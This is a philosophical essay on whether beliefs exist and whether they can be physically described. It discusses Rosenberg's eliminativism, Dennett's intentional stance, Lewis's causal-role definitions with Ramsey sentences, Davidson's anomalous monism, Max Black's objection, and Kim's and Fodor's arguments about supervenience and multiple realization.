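Rosenberg agrees that eliminativism needs a rival theory, and thinks that neuroscientists have begun to supply one. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared a Nobel Prize in 2014 for work on how the brain tracks location. Certain cells in and around a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, which way it is heading and how fast it is moving. A researcher who records which cells fire, how strongly and in what order can work out where the rat is and which path it will choose, without knowing anything about its past. Rosenberg remarks that the researcher does not need the intentional stance to do this. Human brains contain the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so he expects the same to be true of us.

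Predicting a rat's behaviour from its neurons does not show that the rat has no beliefs, just as the Martians' predictions do not show that Mrs Gardner has none. Rosenberg's more serious claim is that nothing in the mechanism resembles a belief. He takes the everyday theory to be that a belief and a desire combine to cause an action because the content of one is relevant to the content of the other. He finds only sequences of firing in the rat's brain. But this counts against beliefs only if they have to be separate items in the brain that cause things by virtue of their content. Dennett never required that, so these findings would not surprise him.

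Neuroscientists themselves call such patterns of firing "representations". Rosenberg answers that they use the word in a special sense, which he takes from Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, an inner state represents something if the state correlates with that thing or shares its structure, and the animal's success at some task depends on that relation. Shea says he leaves aside consciousness, the giving of reasons and resemblance to sentences. Rosenberg reads this as a tacit admission that neuroscience provides no foundation for beliefs. But leaving those features out of an account of place cells does not imply that nothing has them. Shea also calls what such a state represents its "content", and Rosenberg simply denies that having such content is aboutness.

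Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, objects that Rosenberg moves from the claim that a state is not like a sentence to the conclusion that it is not about anything. A state can be directed at an object without stating anything about it, much as a pointing finger can.

### From physics to the end of aboutness

Rosenberg also makes a more general argument in his book *The Atheist's Guide to Reality*. Its premise is that "the physical facts fix all the facts", which *A Guide to Reality, Part 5* explains is meant to include the facts of chemistry and biology. Every brain state is a physical state. Rosenberg cannot see how one clump of matter could be about another, so he concludes that no brain state is about anything. In a passage quoted in *A Guide to Reality, Part 13*, he says that science must deny that we ever really think about the past and the future. He applies this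 to historians who explain Talleyrand's actions by his beliefs and desires. Such causes, in a phrase quoted by van Woudenberg (2020) in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, have "all the reality of phlogiston or epicycles".

Rosenberg shares his first premise with everyone who wants physical facts to determine which things are agents. The premise implies that facts about belief, if there are any, can't differ unless the physical facts do, but it doesn't imply that there are none. It also doesn't help his case that "belief" is not a term in physics, because "function" isn't either, and he relies on biological functions throughout his account of the brain.

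So Rosenberg needs a second premise, and the disagreement becomes clear if we set out three claims that can't all be true:

1. Physical facts fix all the facts.
2. No physical facts could make one thing be about another.
3. Some states are about things.

Rosenberg gives up the third claim, and reductionists such as Millikan give up the second. A property dualist gives up the first, since she thinks that producing beliefs requires special laws as well as physical facts. Feser (2013) agrees with Rosenberg that anyone who counts as real only what science describes has to give up aboutness, but he considers that result incoherent and concludes that science does not describe everything real.

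Rosenberg and the reductionist therefore disagree about the second claim. He supports it mainly by pointing out that nobody has produced a successful physical account of content, though he concedes that theories based on biological function came close. Quine and the dualists started from similar failures and reached different conclusions, which suggests that the failures alone don't favour any of these positions.

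Most people would keep the third claim because their own thoughts so obviously seem to be about things. Rosenberg tries to weaken this impression with an example from Horgan and Tienson. When you first hear the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs", they are just noise. Once you learn that "to dog" means to follow, you hear a sentence saying that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the second experience has a content that the first lacked. Rosenberg says that only the mental images differ. But people often understand a sentence without picturing anything, and an image of one dog behind another would suit many different sentences. If images can't settle what the words mean, that is a reason to doubt that understanding consists in having images, but it doesn't show that nobody understood the sentence.

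### Dennett's "strictly speaking"

Dennett sometimes sounds like an eliminativist. In "Mid-Term Examination", the last chapter of his 1987 book, he writes that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", though talk of them is "practically indispensable". Fodor and Lepore, who quote the passage, say he is sketching a consensus he sees emerging among philosophers. Yet the same book reprints "True Believers", which describes belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon".

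A distinction Dennett borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach makes the two statements easier to reconcile. *Illata* are things that a theory posits as causes, such as viruses. *Abstracta* are things like the equator, which we can locate and reason about but never touch. Dennett counts beliefs as abstracta. In his example, which Stich reports, Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests Jacques, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. Jacques, Sherlock, Tom and Boris all believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but Dennett doubts that they share any one internal state. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for the purpose at hand, so beliefs could still be internal causes.

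If "strictly speaking" means that beliefs are not illata, Dennett's claims are consistent. If it means that there are no beliefs at all, it conflicts with his own appeal to evolution. Fodor and Lepore point out that natural selection can't have favoured true beliefs if nobody has ever had one, just as it can't have favoured the unicorn's horn. They add that taking a stance toward something can neither create facts nor make them disappear. The milder reading therefore seems better, although Dennett invited the other by writing elsewhere of beliefs as "idealized fictions" and of legislating them "right out of existence".

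### Would Dennett's beliefs be our beliefs?

Stich thinks that even if people have beliefs in Dennett's sense, these are not the beliefs we ordinarily ascribe. A perfectly rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he made an arithmetic mistake, or perhaps he knew about the pull of a nearby asteroid and forgot to allow for it. We often explain mistakes in these ways, but neither explanation makes sense for a perfectly rational system.

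According to Stich, Dennett wavers between two replies. The first is that when someone reasons badly, we look for information he lacks or goals we hadn't suspected, and in extreme cases we stop describing him in terms of beliefs. Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. We assume the boy is bad at sums. Nobody's first thought is that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is a cheat.

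The second reply is to allow for imperfectly rational systems and find out which kind best predicts a given person. Dennett once worried that this would be like adding a rule to chess that counts a game with up to *k* illegal moves as legal. He later became friendlier to the idea. Stich prefers this reply too, but he argues that it makes the ideal of perfect rationality unnecessary, because we measure other people against ourselves.

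He gives the example of two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that implied an explosion was coming, but the proof needed a theorem that nobody discovered until six months after the accident, so we excuse him. Otto had memorised the rule that a red light means evacuating the building. He saw the light but claims that evacuating never occurred to him, and we suspect that he is hiding something. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed, so a standard of perfect logic gives no reason to treat them differently. We judge them differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

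This criticism succeeds against the first reply, but it doesn't show that there are no beliefs. Stich's own account runs more risk of that conclusion, since he thinks that beliefs are internal states that help to cause behaviour. If brains turned out not to be organised as everyday talk assumes, then on his account there would be no beliefs. Dennett wanted to protect belief, and with it moral responsibility, from nearly any discovery about the brain. But he admitted that we would change our minds about people who turned out to be puppets controlled by Martians. Stich uses this admission against him, because we could predict the puppets from the intentional stance as well as we can predict anyone. One could say that the puppets' behaviour expresses the Martians' beliefs, but to say so we have to consider what produces the behaviour.

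### Belief as a useful fiction

A fictionalist about belief wants to keep talking about beliefs without supposing that the inner states this talk seems to describe exist. Adam Toon defends such a view in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He thinks we speak of the mind as an inner world containing things like the notes, maps and pictures we use in the outer world. For example, we describe a woman who is about to take her umbrella as though she had a note inside her reading "rain later".

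Metaphors can carry real information. We can tell someone where an Italian town is by saying that it lies on the arch of the boot, without implying that Italy is literally a boot. Fictionalists can therefore explain why belief talk is so useful without expecting neuroscientists to find anything like a note in the brain. They also have no reason to join Churchland in hoping that science will replace such talk.

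But the remark about the town is apt because of where the town really is, and something must similarly make it apt to say that the woman believes it will rain. Presumably it is how she is disposed to behave in various circumstances. We learn nothing useful by applying the same metaphor to the lectern, so which things the metaphor suits must still depend on physical facts. This is the original problem with "agent" replaced by "thing that the metaphor suits". The fictionalist is also close to Dennett. They agree about how people behave, and disagree mainly about whether ordinary speakers who say "she believes it will rain" are claiming that there is something like a note in her head.

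### Can anyone deny that there are beliefs?

A familiar objection is that eliminativists refute themselves, since they seem to believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland answered this simple version with a parody in which someone argues that living things contain a vital spirit, and that anyone who denies it must be dead and therefore can't be making a meaningful denial. Both arguments assume the theory they are meant to defend. An eliminativist can say that whatever she is doing when she speaks, a better theory will describe it without the word "belief".

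The philosopher Paul Boghossian, whom Rosenberg quotes, raises a harder version of this objection. The arguments against mental content don't depend on anything specific to the mind, so they apply equally to words. If nothing has content, the sentence "there are no beliefs" has no content either, and so can't be true.

Rosenberg accepts that he must give up the idea that sentences have truth conditions, and offers a different account of language. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has shown, with proofs and computer simulations, that signalling systems can evolve among things as simple as microorganisms, because those that respond to one another's signals do better. Rosenberg thinks that human language developed from such signals and coordinates behaviour without being about anything. He is also drawn to the view that adding "is true" to a sentence merely repeats it.

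But repeating a sentence is only useful if the sentence means something. If words are just noises that coordinate behaviour, then "people have beliefs" has done so far more successfully than "there are no beliefs", and Rosenberg needs another reason to prefer his own sentence. He suggests that scientific terms pick out real properties, while many everyday terms do not. But a term that picks out a property is about that property, in the ordinary sense of "about". He could reply that the term only correlates with the property in a useful way, but that is roughly what Shea calls content. The objection doesn't prove that there are beliefs, but it moves Rosenberg closer to the reductionist view he set out to reject.

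### Who interprets the interpreter?

Philosophers who accept that beliefs exist but make them depend on interpretation face a different problem. Suppose Anna has beliefs only because Ben interprets her as having them. Ben must have beliefs about Anna to interpret her, so somebody must interpret him. If Carla interprets Ben, she needs an interpreter too. If Anna interprets Ben, each of them has beliefs only because the other already does. The philosopher Robert Williams, quoted in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, warns of "a morass of circularities".

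The 2014 blog post *The Intentional Stance* argues similarly that we are agents. We all take the intentional stance toward things, only a rational agent can do so, and therefore we are all rational agents. Rosenberg would reject the first premise. Dennett could accept the argument, because he holds that if something takes the intentional stance, we can predict its behavior by taking that stance toward it. The argument would be a problem for his view only if people had to be interpreted by someone before they could count as agents.

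His definition has no such requirement, so the regress never starts. It says that a believer's behaviour is *predictable* from the intentional stance. A castaway whom no one has ever met would still have beliefs, just as sugar in a sealed tin is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, discusses a distinction between creatures whose behaviour we can properly describe in terms of beliefs and creatures that give such descriptions. He doubts that human beings ever went through a stage with only the first kind, but the idea of such a stage is coherent.

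This leaves open what sort of interpreter would have to succeed. Bees see ultraviolet light, and someone who knew nothing about optics would misdescribe what they perceive. Lions care about different things from us, and an interpretation that reflected our interests would get them wrong. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* concludes that a correct interpretation can draw on any fact but must not depend on the interpreter's peculiar interests. But every interpreter has an interest in truth, and so has reason to describe creatures in terms of what would make their beliefs true or false, which physicists don't do. On this view, the interpreter's perspective matters to how we study belief but adds nothing to what the world contains.

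Slors raises a problem of circularity that this reply doesn't address. Dennett holds that we can discern beliefs only by adopting the intentional stance, so it would be circular to explain adopting the stance as looking for beliefs and desires. Slors thinks a better explanation would treat the stance as a human social practice, and describe when people use words such as "believe" and what rules they follow. He argues that Dennett can't explain it this way, because Dennett allows that some animals adopt the stance and that people can adopt it toward thermostats, which take no part in human social practices. The point about animals is a real difficulty. The point about thermostats is weaker, since people can extend a practice to things that take no part in it, as when they name storms.

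The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has proposed a solution on Dennett's behalf. Developmental psychologists study creatures that naturally pick out a certain kind of pattern in behaviour. We can identify believers as the things that show this kind of pattern, including the creatures that pick it out. Similarly, we could identify red things as those that normal human eyes group together, without first saying what redness is. Identifying believers this way would tell us that the woman belongs in the class and the lectern doesn't, but not what the members have in common apart from their effect on creatures like us.

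## Can one state have both a physical and an intentional description?

Someone who wants to hold that beliefs exist without adding anything to the physical world can say that a belief is a physical state under another description. The 2014 blogger thought this was Dennett's best option but doubted that a suitable description exists. Several philosophers have tried to supply one, building on a point about names that the German logician Gottlob Frege made in 1892.

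### One planet, two names

"The evening star" names a bright body that appears in the west after sunset, and "the morning star" names one that appears in the east before dawn. Both are the planet Venus. Frege noticed that "the morning star is the morning star" is uninformative, while "the morning star is the evening star" reports an astronomical discovery, even though both sentences equate Venus with itself. He therefore distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. The two names have the same reference but different senses, so astronomers had to learn that they name one planet by observing the sky, not just by thinking about what the names mean.

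The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the same idea in *Sensations and brain processes* (1959) to argue that sensations are brain processes. His preferred example is lightning, which is an electrical discharge. The flash and the discharge are one thing, not two things that always occur together. A detective can correlate a burglar with his footprints because they are two things, but nobody can correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes the burglar. In the same way, someone who says that sensations are *correlated* with brain processes is already treating them as two things.

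One objection is that people can talk perfectly well about their aches while knowing nothing about the brain. Aristotle could, for example, though he thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body. Smart replies that people also talked about lightning before they knew anything about electricity. Another objection is that we can imagine turning to stone and still having aches. Smart answers that we can also imagine that lightning is purely optical, even though it is electrical.

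Astronomers can track Venus from its evening position to its morning one, but nobody can track a sensation in the same way and find that it is a group of neurons. Smart accepts this. Experiments can show that sensations depend on the brain and not the liver, but he thinks no experiment could settle whether sensations *are* brain processes or only accompany them. He compares the view that they only accompany them to that of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that God created the Earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's view fits all the evidence but leaves millions of facts unexplained. Smart rejects it, and the view that sensations only accompany brain processes, on grounds of simplicity.

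### Smart's topic-neutral descriptions

Smart suggests that "I have an orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on in me that is like what goes on when I am awake, my eyes are open and there is an orange in good light in front of me. He calls words such as "something" and "like" *topic-neutral*, because they leave open whether the thing in question is physical. The report could therefore describe a brain process without mentioning the brain, just as a man who has never heard of doctors can truly say that someone is in the room when that person is a doctor.

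Smart meant this as an account of sensations. According to *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, he was inclined to follow the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle in treating beliefs as dispositions to behave in certain ways. But we can try the method on a belief. Saying that a woman believes it is raining would mean that something is going on in her that is like what goes on when she is awake and looking at rain.

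A woman who is looking at rain and believes it is raining also blinks, feels a chill, and remembers the washing on the line. The description fits the chill as well as the belief unless we say in what respect the two occasions are alike. Smart recognized that his account requires that we can report a likeness without being able to say what it consists in, and he wasn't sure that we can.

Lewis's solution in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) is to describe a state by its typical causes or effects and leave out whatever merely happens at the same time. This rules out the blink, which would have happened anyway, but not the chill, which the rain also caused. To distinguish the belief from the chill, we need to state their effects.

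### Lewis's definition by causal role

Lewis's example is a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that results from setting the right combination and that lets the lock open when someone gently pulls it. We can know this without knowing what is inside. Suppose we then take the lock apart and find a row of slotted discs. Setting the right combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So in this lock, being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

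This differs from Smart's appeal to simplicity. If "unlocked" means the state with those causes and effects, and the lined-up slots are the state with those causes and effects, the identity follows logically.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) extends the method to all mental terms. He compares everyday psychology to a detective's story about the murder of Mr Body. The detective says that X, Y and Z planned it, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. He never explains who X, Y and Z are, but we learn from the story what the letters stand for. If we discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, we have to conclude that they are X, Y and Z.

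Everyday psychology takes the place of the story. It consists of platitudes about how mental states, the senses and behaviour affect one another, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The following miniature theory has only three:

1. Rain falling in front of a woman's open eyes causes her to see rain.
2. Seeing rain causes her to believe that it is raining.
3. Believing that it is raining causes her to carry an umbrella out of the door.

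First we pick out the mental terms, which are "seeing rain" and "believing that it is raining". The other terms belong to the broad physical vocabulary. (If "umbrella" seems to imply that somebody designed the thing for a purpose, we can describe its shape instead.)

Next we replace each mental term with a variable. Rain in front of her eyes causes a state *X*, *X* causes a state *Y*, and *Y* causes her to carry an umbrella out of the door. Then we say that there are such states. If *r* is the rain in front of her eyes, *u* is her carrying the umbrella out, and *C* means "causes", this becomes

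*∃X ∃Y [C(r, X) & C(X, Y) & C(Y, u)]*.

Philosophers call this a *Ramsey sentence*, after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. It has no mental terms, but it still means that two states connect the rain to the umbrella. We can define believing that it is raining as the state that takes the place of *Y* in the only pair of states that makes the formula true.

The last step is a task for neuroscience. Suppose researchers found that rain in front of the woman's eyes causes a pattern of neural firing *N₁*, which causes another pattern *N₂*, which causes her to carry the umbrella out. If no other pair of states fits, then seeing rain is *N₁* and believing that it is raining is *N₂*.

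### What the toy theory needs

In a real brain, many pairs would fit our definition. A signal passes from the retina through the optic nerve and the visual areas to the parts of the brain that control movement, and any two successive stages could be *X* and *Y*. A state of the woman's optic nerve might therefore count as her belief. Lewis says that when more than one set of things fits a theory, the theory's terms name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

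Adding more platitudes solves this problem. She can also come to believe that it is raining by hearing drops on the roof or by being told, which rules out the optic nerve. The belief can also make her bring in the washing or say "yes" when somebody asks whether it is raining, which rules out the signal that moves her arm towards the umbrella. We need a state with many possible causes and many possible effects. Such a state could produce the kind of behaviour described in Bennett's unity condition, which no single link between stimulus and movement could explain.

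The third platitude is also false of a woman who enjoys getting wet. We can correct it by saying that believing it is raining *and wanting to stay dry* together cause her to take the umbrella. This brings back Chisholm's circle of beliefs and desires, but we can give the desire a variable, *Z*, and define all three states at once. Similarly, in algebra, we can't find *x* from *x + y* = 10 or *x − y* = 4 alone, but we can solve the two equations together to get *x* = 7 and *y* = 3.

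Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes be true. Similarly, if the detective said that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, we would still conclude that he had found the murderers. If no states came close to fitting the platitudes, "belief" would refer to nothing and the eliminativists would be right.

The number of beliefs is a greater difficulty. Our definition worked because rain often causes the belief that it is raining, but nothing so simple causes the belief that there is no largest prime number. Lewis suggests that we treat belief as one relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in degrees centigrade relates objects to numbers, instead of defining countless separate states. We can then state platitudes about what people who believe any given proposition tend to do. Thermometers give us a way to assign the numbers, but we would still need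 a rule that assigns the proposition *it is raining* to *N₂* and not some other proposition. Lewis proposed such a rule in "Radical Interpretation" (1974).

### Is there a state that plays the role?

In another species, or even another person, a different neural state might have the same causes and effects as *N₂*, just as a lock that works by magnets can be unlocked without having slots. Lewis accepts this, and distinguishes a mental state from the attribute of having it. In the woman, the state is *N₂*, while the attribute is being in *some* state with the right causes and effects. A robot without neurons could share that attribute. Lewis draws a comparison with the colour of his socks, which is blue, although to call something blue is not to say that it is the colour of his socks.

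In later work, Lewis says that mental states are "contingently identical" to neural states. He can therefore accept that *N₂* might have occurred without being a belief about rain. If surgeons rewired the woman's brain so that *N₂* made her sneeze, *N₂* would no longer have the effects that a belief about rain must have.

Lewis can offer "the state with these typical causes and these typical effects" to the blogger who doubted that another description exists. This description contains no mental terms, and whether anything satisfies it depends on physical facts. The woman has a state that satisfies it and the lectern doesn't, since nothing rain does to a lectern makes it carry umbrellas, bring in washing or answer questions. Lewis has shown what form the description would take and given reasons to think it can be completed, but nobody has written out the full list of causes and effects for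 even one belief.

Lewis's method also requires an inner state that plays the role, and there may not be one. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, says that identifying the part of a person's brain that realises a belief would be the best guarantee that beliefs cause behaviour. But Klempner agrees with Dennett that having a belief is being disposed to behave in certain ways, and doubts that anyone could isolate a belief in the brain. Suppose that Dennett's robot Sally carries an umbrella whenever it rains because of thousands of small processes, none of which plays the role of *Y*. Then Sally has no belief about rain by Lewis's definition, though she has one by Dennett's.

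### Davidson's three principles

Davidson argues that mental events are physical without defining belief at all. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, begins with three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical events as causes.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them both.
3. No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives two examples of the first principle. Rain causes someone to believe it is raining, and a decision to scratch one's head causes an arm to go up. Davidson assumes the second principle. A strict law has no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal". "People who believe it is raining take umbrellas" isn't strict, and Chisholm showed that we can list its exceptions only by mentioning more beliefs and desires.

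Davidson also had a deeper reason for the third principle. When we decide what someone believes, we try to make sense of her beliefs, desires and actions together, and we reconsider whether she holds a belief if it fits badly with the rest. Physicists don't have to do this when they measure her brain. He concluded that no law without exceptions could connect mental and physical descriptions.

The principles seem inconsistent. The rain caused the woman's belief, so by the second principle a strict law must cover the two events. But by the third, there is no strict law about beliefs.

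Davidson removes the conflict by pointing out that laws apply to events under certain descriptions, while one event causes another however we describe them. In an example adapted from his earlier work, Tuesday's paper reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's reports the damage it caused on page 13. So the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13. There is no law about page numbers, but there may well be one that covers the same two events described in terms of pressure and force.

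Similarly, a strict law can cover the rain and the woman's coming to believe that it is raining if the second event has another description. That description must be physical, because no strict law contains mental terms. Davidson counts any event with a physical description as a physical event. He called his view *anomalous monism*. It holds that all events are physical, but no strict laws connect their mental and physical descriptions.

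The argument is ingenious, but a doubter learns little from it. If Davidson is right, every belief that has physical causes or effects has *some* physical description. But he doesn't say what it is, and the description of one person's belief need not help us find the description of anyone else's. Lipski (2016), in *Intentionality and Neuroscience*, more usefully suggests that researchers may be able to translate between mental and neural descriptions locally, and that some translations may apply only to one person for a limited time. That would be compatible with Davidson's view, because a translation can be useful without being a strict law.

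### Does it matter that the event is a belief?

Many philosophers objected that, on Davidson's view, an event's being a belief makes no difference to what it causes. Davidson says that all causation depends on strict laws and that these laws concern only physical properties. So the event that made the woman pick up her umbrella seems to have done so because of its physical properties, and its being a belief about rain seems as irrelevant as the fact that Dretske's brick came from Hoboken. Kim raises a similar objection, the exclusion argument, against anyone who thinks that mental properties are irreducible.

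In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson replied that the objection misunderstands causation, which is a relation between two events. Whether it holds doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. He therefore thought it made no sense to say that an event caused something *as* a physical event, or *by virtue of* its physical properties. He added that mental properties do make a difference, because two events can't differ mentally unless they also differ physically. If the woman had not believed it was raining, something physical would have been different, and she might have left her umbrella behind.

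The first part of this reply doesn't remove the worry. Even if causation is only a relation between events, the brick's weight helps to explain why the window broke, and the fact that it came from Hoboken doesn't. Davidson can't ignore explanation, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* says he holds that we explain actions causally when we give the agent's reasons. The second part is too weak. The shadow of the hand that rang the doorbell couldn't have been different unless something else was different too, but the shadow didn't ring the bell.

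### Max Black's objection

An older objection applies to every version of redescription. Smart called it the strongest he faced, and he thought the philosopher Max Black had first raised it with him. Stephen White later developed it into an argument for property dualism.

In the Venus example, "the evening star" picks out the planet by one property, appearing in the evening, and "the morning star" picks it out by another, appearing in the morning. Because the properties are different, it took astronomers to discover that there was only one planet.

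Now suppose someone discovers that the woman's belief that it is raining is the brain state *N₂*. The name "*N₂*" picks out this state by a physical property, namely which neurons are firing. The phrase "her belief that it is raining" seems to pick it out by a different property, being about rain. If so, the state has both properties. And if being about rain isn't a physical property, property dualism is true even though the belief is a brain state.

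A physicalist could say that being about rain is also a brain property, *B*. But nobody could discover this identity by reasoning alone either. By the same argument, "being about rain" and "*B*" must pick out that property in two different ways, which requires two more properties. The physicalist then has to explain those too, and the process seems endless.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Block discusses the argument as it applies to the feeling of pain. He asks what property we use to pick out the feeling when we think about it, and lists five possible answers. The property could be mental, physical, non-physical or topic-neutral, or there might be no such property because we refer to the feeling directly. Defenders of the argument say that a physicalist can only answer that the property is topic-neutral, and that this is true only if we can analyse the concept of pain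 in terms of causes and effects.

### Replies for pain and for belief

Smart and Lewis answer that we pick out a pain in topic-neutral terms, either by its similarity to what goes on when our skin is damaged or by its typical causes and effects. Block rejects this because a creature that had never felt anything could think of pain as "whatever makes people say 'ouch'" without thinking of the feeling in the way we do.

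This criticism is much weaker against beliefs, since most of them aren't experiences and so have no feeling for an account to leave out. Block himself says the argument depends on a concept that involves a feeling. If we pick out a pain as the cause of "ouch", there is no special problem about consciousness, though he allows that there may be one about intentionality. Lewis can therefore say that we pick out the woman's belief by its causal role. Philosophers such as Horgan and Tienson, who think aboutness comes from conscious experience, will disagree, but they need to defend that claim first.

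The philosopher John Perry suggests that we can also pick out a sensation just by attending to it, as "this sensation". Block objects that this again replaces our concept of the feeling with a different one. Perry's suggestion wouldn't help much with beliefs anyway. "This thought I am having" picks out a thought about rain in the same way as a thought about taxes, so it doesn't explain what makes one about rain and the other about taxes.

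Block proposes that when we think about a feeling, the feeling itself, or a faint image of it, serves as a sample in the thought. We then pick out the feeling by means of itself, so there is no second property to explain. Tartaglia, in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, replies that such concepts suit only dualists and that physicalists should give them up. Even if the proposal works for pain, it is hard to extend to beliefs that have no feeling to serve as a sample.

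White argued that the property we use to pick out a feeling can't be physical, because we can't know by reasoning alone that any physical description picks out the same feeling. Block also replies that a property can be physical even if we can't tell this from the way we think of it. In his example, someone thinks of an object as "that very wet thing". She picks it out by its wetness, and to be wet is to be covered or soaked with H₂O, so she is using a physical property even if she has never heard of hydrogen or oxygen.

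The same could be true of being about rain. Perhaps a state's causes, effects or biological function make it about rain, without people who talk about beliefs knowing this. "Wet" applied to things because of physical facts long before anyone could explain wetness in physical terms, which counts against the blogger's view that agency would already have to be intelligible from the physical stance.

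A dualist can grant that a property has a hidden physical side but insist that the side we grasp is mental. Block answers that a side of a property is just another property, which could also be physical in a way that isn't obvious to us. This exchange could repeat indefinitely. Chemists ended it for wetness by explaining what makes a thing wet, and someone has to explain what makes a mental state be about rain to end it for belief.

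Lewis outlines an explanation of what makes a mental description true of a physical state. If it can be completed, "her belief that it is raining" picks out *N₂* by its causal role, which we can describe in the broad physical vocabulary. Davidson says that the woman's belief has both a mental and a physical description, and that its mental description couldn't be different without some physical difference. But he doesn't explain what makes the mental description true of a physical event, so he has no answer to Max Black's question of whether being about rain is a physical property.

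## If physical facts decide agency, must a physical definition of it exist?

Lewis described what a physical definition of belief would look like, but nobody has completed one. Still, if physical facts decide which things are agents, we might think a physical definition of agency must exist, whether or not anyone finds it. The 2014 blogger's case against redescription relied on a similar assumption, which we can test in a world small enough to check completely.

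### A world with three physical facts

Imagine a world with only three physical facts, each either on (1) or off (0). The world has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. Suppose it contains an agent only when its state is 101, 110 or 111.

In this world the physical facts decide whether there is an agent, since anyone who knows the three digits can look up the answer. We can also turn the list of states into a definition. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the three facts, there is an agent if and only if

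*(p & not-q & r) or (p & q & not-r) or (p & q & r)*.

This simplifies to *p & (q or r)*, or in words, "the first and at least one other". The definition uses only physical terms.

The same method gives a definition for each of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the eight states into those with an agent and those without. It would fail only if the physical facts didn't decide whether there was an agent. If 110 sometimes came with an agent and sometimes without, no combination of *p*, *q* and *r* could distinguish the two cases.

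With 300 such facts there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If the states with agents followed a simple rule, the definition could still be short. If they were scattered at random, any definition would almost certainly be too long for anyone to write down, because there are far more ways to scatter them than there are short definitions. So if physical facts decide agency in a finite world, a physical definition must exist, but it may be too long to use.

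### Kim's argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that philosophers took up the idea of determination partly because they hoped to avoid stronger relations, such as identity and definability. They wanted a weaker relation because the same mental or economic property can occur in physically very different things.

Kim argued that determination brings something very like a definition back. His argument extends the method for eight states to a world of any size:

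1. Take any possible agent and combine all its physical properties into one complete description, *P₁*. If surroundings and history matter to agency, include them.
2. If physical facts determine agency, anything else that fits *P₁* is also an agent.
3. Write a complete description of every other possible agent in the same way.
4. Join all the descriptions with "or".

The result is

*x is an agent if and only if P₁x or P₂x or P₃x or …*

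Every agent fits one of the descriptions, because we wrote one for each, and by the second step, everything that fits one is an agent. So if we may combine physical properties without limit, some physical property always coincides with agency.

The list may be infinite, and some philosophers have doubted that joining properties with "or" always produces another property. Kim thought an infinite combination of properties was no more problematic than the sum of an infinite series of numbers. He seems right that infinity alone is no objection. Weighing less than a kilogram means having one of infinitely many exact weights, and that property is easy to understand. But we understand it because we have a rule for which weights belong on the list, and Kim's argument provides no such rule for agents.

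The argument also leaves open whether agency *is* the physical property that coincides with it. Suppose the laws of the three-fact world never allow the state 011. Then "the first and at least one other" is true in exactly the same lawful states as "at least two of the three". They are still different properties, because if the laws allowed 011, only "at least two of the three" would be true in that state. A property dualist, who thinks that physical facts determine agency only through laws of nature, can therefore accept Kim's list for worlds with our laws but deny that agency is the physical property the list specifies.

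### Octopuses, money and jade

In the 1960s, Putnam argued that the physical descriptions on such a list would have little in common. If hunger were a single kind of brain state, a hungry octopus would be in the same kind of physical state as a hungry mammal, although their nervous systems are very different. Philosophers call it *multiple realization* when different physical states or mechanisms can fill the same role. A simple example is a bicycle lock that can be unlocked by discs or by magnets.

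In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) used multiple realization to argue that sciences such as psychology and economics don't reduce to physics. Suppose economists have a law that all situations of kind *S₁* bring about situations of kind *S₂*. To reduce this law in the sense Fodor rejected, we find physical kinds *P₁* and *P₂* that always coincide with *S₁* and *S₂*, respectively, and derive the economic law from a physical law that *P₁* brings about *P₂*.

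Fodor thought the first step usually fails. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) quotes his example of monetary exchange, which people can make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but the exchanges don't all belong to a single physical kind. We could join their physical descriptions with "or", but Fodor denied that a law of physics could be about whatever fits the combined description. He concluded that economists can have laws about money that no physicist could state.

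According to Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, Fodor and Kim both think that physical particles and fields make up everything that economists and psychologists study, and that the laws of microphysics are complete in their own domain. They disagree about whether other sciences have kinds, laws and explanations that don't reduce to those of physics, as Fodor thinks and Kim denies.

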